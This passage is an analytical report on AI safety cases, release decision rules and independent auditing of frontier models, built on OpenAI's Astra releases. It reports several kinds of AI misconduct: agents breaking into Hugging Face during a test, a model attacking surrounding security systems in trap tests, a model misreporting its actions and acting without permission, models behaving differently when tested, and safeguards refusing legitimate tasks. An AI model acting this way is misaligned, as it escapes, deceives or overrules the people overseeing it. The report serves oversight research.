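A further side-claim, that the steps follow each other without delay, had a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all seven confidences gives 0.17. Adding the seven doubts (one minus each confidence) gives 1.5, so the lower limit is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which the researchers rounded up to zero. For 95% confidence in this small part of the case, each of the seven confidences would have to be about 99.3%. The researchers doubt that anyone could justify numbers that high, especially for predictions about what a company's executives will do. The lower limit does not require the claims to be independent, although the researchers say it does.

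The calculation was more useful for comparing defeaters. One defeater was that earlier attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks, and another was that executives under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown plan. With invented values, refuting the first raised overall confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting the second raised it only to 0.20. The researchers combined this gain with the chance that each defeater was right and the work needed to investigate it, and ranked the first as the higher priority.

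The researchers adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own, so that other people could reproduce the probabilities. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The rounds ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward the copies whose answers had changed least.

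On 100 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, posted after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, and its forecasts were less extreme. The human forecasts dated from the end of each question, when people could have had months of extra information, so the researchers think the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage. However, good calibration does not show that the panel could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

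The panel then estimated the chance that each of the template's eight defeaters was right. It gave seven of them between 62% and 73%, including the one that evaluators under pressure might choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning. Over ten repetitions, the standard deviations were 4 to 7 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues take this low spread as a sign of reliability, but copies of one model can repeat the same mistake, and weighting by consistency doesn't correct it. The researchers checked answers to the forecasting questions against outcomes, but no one can do that with these estimates.

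The trial also revealed a problem that better measurements would not solve. The developer monitors for new kinds of attack because it can't predict them. But if the monitoring is in doubt, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which depends on how harmful those unpredictable attacks would be. The researchers suggest putting more emphasis on resilience to unforeseen attacks.

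### Whether confidence in an argument should be a number

Putting a number on confidence in a case would help a developer see which doubts matter most, compare two versions of the case and decide when to stop gathering evidence, but many safety engineers distrust such numbers. In interviews with 19 practitioners, cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Some doubted that a single figure could capture qualitative evidence. The one with a positive view had used Bayesian networks, which represent how claims depend on each other, and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

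Barrett and colleagues also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proposed formulas can give implausible results. The formulas' inventors usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against historical records. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the formulas need more validation before anyone uses them to help justify releasing a critical system.

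The formulas in Assurance 2.0 can also give implausible results, because they give lower scores to more thorough assessments. Suppose one assessor gives a claim as a whole 90%, while another splits it into four necessary parts, examines each closely and gives each 95%. Multiplying the four scores gives 81%, and adding the doubts gives a lower limit of 80%. One of the assessors must have misjudged something, since 90% for the whole is incompatible with four independent parts at 95%. The formulas don't show which one, and a developer who wanted a high score could leave the claim whole.

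Bloomfield and Rushby expect Graydon and Holloway's criticism not to apply to Assurance 2.0, because it assigns numbers only to arguments whose logic has already been checked, and because its formulas are conservative. But adding up doubts is conservative only about how the claims are related, so the result can still be too high if the individual confidence estimates are too high. To avoid penalizing thorough cases, Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to raise the result by a factor that reflects the better justification. This reintroduces the personal judgement that the formula was meant to limit, and Barrett and colleagues call such adjustments ad hoc.

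The two sides partly agree. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values have little significance and that the numbers are best used for comparisons, mainly in less critical systems. If a decision depends on a probability, they recommend stating it in the claim and arguing for it explicitly, as the road-sign case does with its 3% limit. The data can then support the number, while doubts about the data remain as defeaters for people to resolve. Bloomfield and colleagues take a similar approach in their templates. They call the calculation of confidence a research topic and expect that in many cases assessors will judge whether any significant doubt remains.

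### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and governments have taken up safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, partly because industries such as nuclear power and aviation already use them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the AI versions leave out much of what those industries do. If the methods differ, the record of safety cases in those industries is not a reason to trust the AI versions.

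Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise the timing of frontier safety cases, many of which argue that a finished model is safe because tests just before release found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft manufacturers test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but they justify an engine's safety mainly by the design decisions they made to prevent accidents. A case that starts at release can easily become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber-misuse template for resting its claim about new attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues had to expand this claim before they could assess it.

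Feakins and colleagues propose that developers start the case before training and update it until they retire the model. Developers would log each hazard and what they did about it. To stop a model from helping people make biological weapons, for instance, they could limit dangerous material in the training data, train the model to refuse requests, add further safeguards and monitor use after release. A named person would accept responsibility for the remaining risk. The paper sketches such an argument for weapons-related capabilities and for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

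The sketch takes its evidence from published research on several systems, so it shows what a case could look like but doesn't test whether the approach leads to better decisions. The use of safety cases in other industries also offers only limited support. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective. The point about timing doesn't depend on how well safety cases have worked elsewhere, because tests before release can miss rare failures or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

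One principle in British safety law is especially hard to transfer from other industries. Under it, companies must reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest using this principle for even a tiny chance of human extinction, where the possible harm seems unlimited. But if the harm is unlimited, almost no cost would be too high, so the principle gives no clear point at which to stop reducing risk.

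The people who write a case usually work for the company that wants to release the system, which encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a developer who tests a model's hacking ability on tasks that happen not to reveal it. They recommend that the team first attack its own argument, for instance by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Colleagues from outside the team, and then independent reviewers, should look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. Barrett and colleagues cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

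Reviewing a case for deployment has been compared to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence roughly cancel out. But both sides in a trial can call witnesses, while reviewers who see only the tests that a developer chose to run can't find out what other tests would have shown, even if they can question the ones they see. Reviewers therefore need access to the model and time to run their own tests.

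The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposes that developers focus on collecting evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues, who cite him, reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development. Another proposal is to review a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

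## How much evidence is enough to release a system, and who checks it

An assurance case can end with a probability that a system is defective. The decision to release the system also depends on what people gain if it works and what they lose if it doesn't. A 2% chance of a defect may be acceptable in a program that recommends films but far too high in a pacemaker.

### A rule for release

Let B be the benefit of releasing a sound system, L the loss from releasing a defective one, and d the probability, given all the evidence, that the system is defective. If withholding the system brings neither gain nor loss, releasing it is worth (1 − d)B − dL on average. This is positive only if

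d < B/(B + L).

When the loss from releasing a defective system is 99 times the benefit of releasing a sound one, the highest acceptable chance of a defect is 1%. The check in the earlier example, where 10% of candidates were defective at the start, leaves a 2.3% chance, so it is not enough. How much a second check helps depends on how many of the defects missed by the first it catches, as the table shows for 1,000 candidates.

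| Second check | Defective candidates still passing | Working candidates still passing | Chance of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Same error rates, independent mistakes | 4 | 812 | 0.5% |
| Misses half of what the first check missed | 10 | 812 | 1.2% |
| Repeats all the first check's mistakes | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

To bring the chance below 1%, the second check has to catch at least 59% of the defective systems that got past the first. If two teams run the same tests, the second may catch far fewer.

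The rule assumes that whoever decides on the release counts the whole loss. A developer that receives all the benefit but would bear only a tenth of the loss has a limit of 9.2%, and would release the system after one check. Lawsuits can make the developer bear more of the loss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 loss-of-control incidents. The best known happened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability.

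The rule also considers only two options, releasing now or never releasing. In the example, releasing after one check loses 1.29B on average. Running the independent second check and releasing only what passes gains 0.48B for each candidate that passed the first check, so the second check is worth running if it costs less than 0.48B per candidate.

Releasing to a few users first can do even better. Suppose the developer first serves 1% of users, this stage exposes 90% of defects, and both benefit and loss grow in proportion to the number of users. The first stage loses about 0.01B on average, but if no problems appear, the chance of a defect falls to 0.2%. The whole plan gains about 0.73B on average.

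That calculation fails if the harm doesn't grow with the number of users or can't be undone. One user with a dangerous model could start an epidemic, and nobody can recall stolen model weights. For such harms, most of the evidence has to be gathered before anyone uses the system, and sometimes before training finishes.

### What laws and standards require

Four of the main texts on machine learning in Europe, in American medicine and in road vehicles set neither a value for d nor even a minimum accuracy, though regulators could in principle do so.

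| Text | Evidence required or recommended | Numerical level | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for high-risk systems | Risk management, tests against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, stated accuracy, resilience to errors and attacks | None: accuracy must be "appropriate" | The provider for most listed uses, an outside body for some biometric systems and many regulated products |
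| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), draft guidance on AI-enabled device software (2025) | Validation on data kept separate from development and representative of the intended patients, with results for subgroups and measures of uncertainty | None that applies to all devices | The FDA |
| UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products | A safety case covering hazards, design, testing and data, with indicators to track after release | None | An assessor independent of the design team |
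| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), on AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI component, suitable data, analysis of its errors, tests, an assurance argument and monitoring | None | The manufacturer, since the document creates no approval body |

The EU AI Act doesn't set a single required accuracy, which would make little sense for uses as different as sorting job applications and controlling critical infrastructure. As a result, two companies could sell exam-marking systems with accuracies of 90% and 97%, and each could argue that its own figure was appropriate. The Act limits this freedom by requiring providers to set their test thresholds beforehand, so they can't lower them after seeing the results. Providers must also state the accuracy in the instructions for use, where buyers can compare it with a rival's.

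The vehicle standards require a safety argument rather than a minimum number of test miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that convincing evidence would take 275 million miles without a death, and a minimum that high would keep every new system off the road. The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the argument is good, and two competent assessors may disagree.

American medical devices have the strongest outside check of the four, because the FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market. In its 2007 guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. A manufacturer that has only compared its test with an imperfect test should report agreement instead.

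### Who has to prove what

Developers of frontier models largely set their own thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes how California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on companies to design their risk practices and disclose the supporting evidence, while government bodies verify the claims. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires such safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The framework does not quantify how small the risk must be.

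One way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" this level for GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do these things, but it paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring the model's use for risky actions.

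This put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to continue. The choice matters because a test that finds nothing may have missed the capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and its tests would reveal the danger 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. To bring it below 1%, the tests would have to reveal the danger about 98% of the time. A developer therefore has a reason to improve its tests if it must rule the capability out before continuing, but a reason to leave them weak if it may continue until somebody demonstrates the capability.

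On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did reach Critical. The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but its training data might have included the answers. The researchers therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

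The release also depended on the claim that the safeguards were good enough, for which the evidence was less direct. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, so classifiers and monitoring would have to stop the requests that the model didn't refuse.

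OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and a model that recognised the trap might behave differently elsewhere. OpenAI notes that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions.

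OpenAI treated uncertainty about Astra's capability as a reason for caution, but when it was uncertain about the model's safeguards, it relied on its own judgement that they were sufficient. The safeguards can also falsely reject legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and other weapons before establishing that the model needed them. In one of its trials, people drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The groups were small, and each average had a margin of about 13 points, but Anthropic decided it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for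 earlier models. Caution had a fairly small downside because a false alarm would lead to extra safeguards rather than a cancelled release.

Rejections help show whether a release process works, because a process that has only ever approved models might approve anything. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview, according to which the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court evidence that the company's board-level safety committee had twice formally requested a delay, but says it does not know when or why.

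### A safety case before training

A review just before release can't prevent harms that occur during testing or training. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside a test, and OpenAI's later incidents included an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, and doubts that one for AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

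*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a proposed procedure for approving training runs. The training team writes a case covering the model's training, its isolation from other systems and the monitoring of its actions. A colleague outside the team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

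Letting any one reviewer veto a run stops more flawed runs, but also more sound ones. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10% chance of rejecting a sound case. Together they would stop 87.5% of the flawed runs and about 27% of the sound ones. But if all three rely on the same summary and miss the same flaws, they would stop only 50% of the flawed runs. The dissenting report may therefore matter more than the number of vetoes, because it can give the reviewers information that the training team left out.

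The proposal partly answers Feakins and colleagues' objection that safety cases for AI start too late. But as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, it covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. The reviewers are also employees of the company that wants to train the model. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case, but not a veto.

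By 18 November, OpenAI had extended its reviews to later stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access.

Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, suggested applying the same burden of proof to the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Altman and Brockman would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step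 reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

### Bringing in outsiders

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and names neither a common auditor nor a test method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what independence means, so two companies could meet the same commitment with very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave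 both points undefined.

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all* reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a register of evaluators. Neither law settled whether developers must admit evaluators to their offices or what makes an audit adequate. Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on both questions by November.

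OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November and linked the agreements to the accord. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes each agreement and shows that the terms differ widely.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
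| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

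These studies could find serious faults, but none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one for judging whether a release decision like the one on Astra followed the company's framework.

### Access, money and the freedom to publish

Altman promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access", but the arrangements fall short of that. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that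 it expects to deepen the relationships.

Auditors need to talk to a company's staff because documents show only what somebody thought to write down. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies and says that an auditor with a million documents and no access to people can't get anything done. But Chiodo also warns that auditors who share an office and social evenings with the staff find it harder to criticise them. Rotating the auditors, or having a second team outside the company review their conclusions, could reduce that risk while still letting auditors talk to staff.

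Testing a model from inside the company may also affect the results. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an assessor using an employee's account could see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

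Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing, though not what. METR had less freedom with its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had to approve.

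Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if the company decides much of what it covers and sets different terms for each assessor. But a laboratory has good reasons to protect its model weights and security details, and even limited access gives outsiders evidence they would otherwise lack. If laboratories had to publish the full terms, including every request they refused, readers could judge how much the limits matter.

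Companies usually choose and pay the organisations that assess them, which creates a further conflict of interest. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators are careful about what they say because they want to be invited back. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

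Letting developers shop for an assessor can make assessments unreliable even when each assessor is competent. Suppose four assessors each have a 20% chance of passing a defective system, and their mistakes are independent. If the developer can consult all four and publish only the best result, a defective system passes 59% of the time. If someone else picks one assessor at random, the figure stays at 20%, and if all four must agree, it falls to 0.16%. Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Such a fund would remove assessors' incentive to please developers only if developers could no longer choose their assessors.

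Making assessments compulsory would prevent companies from refusing them, but it could also change their purpose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only trying to satisfy a legal requirement. A rule that gives assessors the right to follow up on what they find leaves less room for this than one that only requires a finished report.

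### How accurate is the assessor?

Even an independent assessor with full access can be wrong, and its error rates can be measured like any other verifier's. Mother Jones reported that METR and a colleague from another organisation had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

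The most direct way to test an assessor is to plant faults for it to find. Researchers can train some models to misbehave in a specific way, leave others alone, and ask the assessor to tell them apart without revealing how many are faulty. If the assessor finds 18 of 20 planted faults, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. Researchers need the untouched models to measure how often the assessor reports a fault that isn't there.

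*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a small version of this test that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and gave it to four teams. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the aim, and the one that could only send it questions did not. Four teams are too few to measure the effect of access, but the same design with more models could show how much accuracy assessors lose when their access is restricted.

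Two assessors who study the same system separately can also use natural faults to estimate how many they missed. Suppose one finds 12 problems, the other finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second assessor found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds. If the second assessor also found two thirds of all the problems, there are 10 × 12/8 = 15 in total, and the two together missed one. Assessors who use similar methods tend to find the same problems, which makes the estimate of what they missed too low. OpenAI's four assessors are each studying something different, so their reports can't be compared this way.
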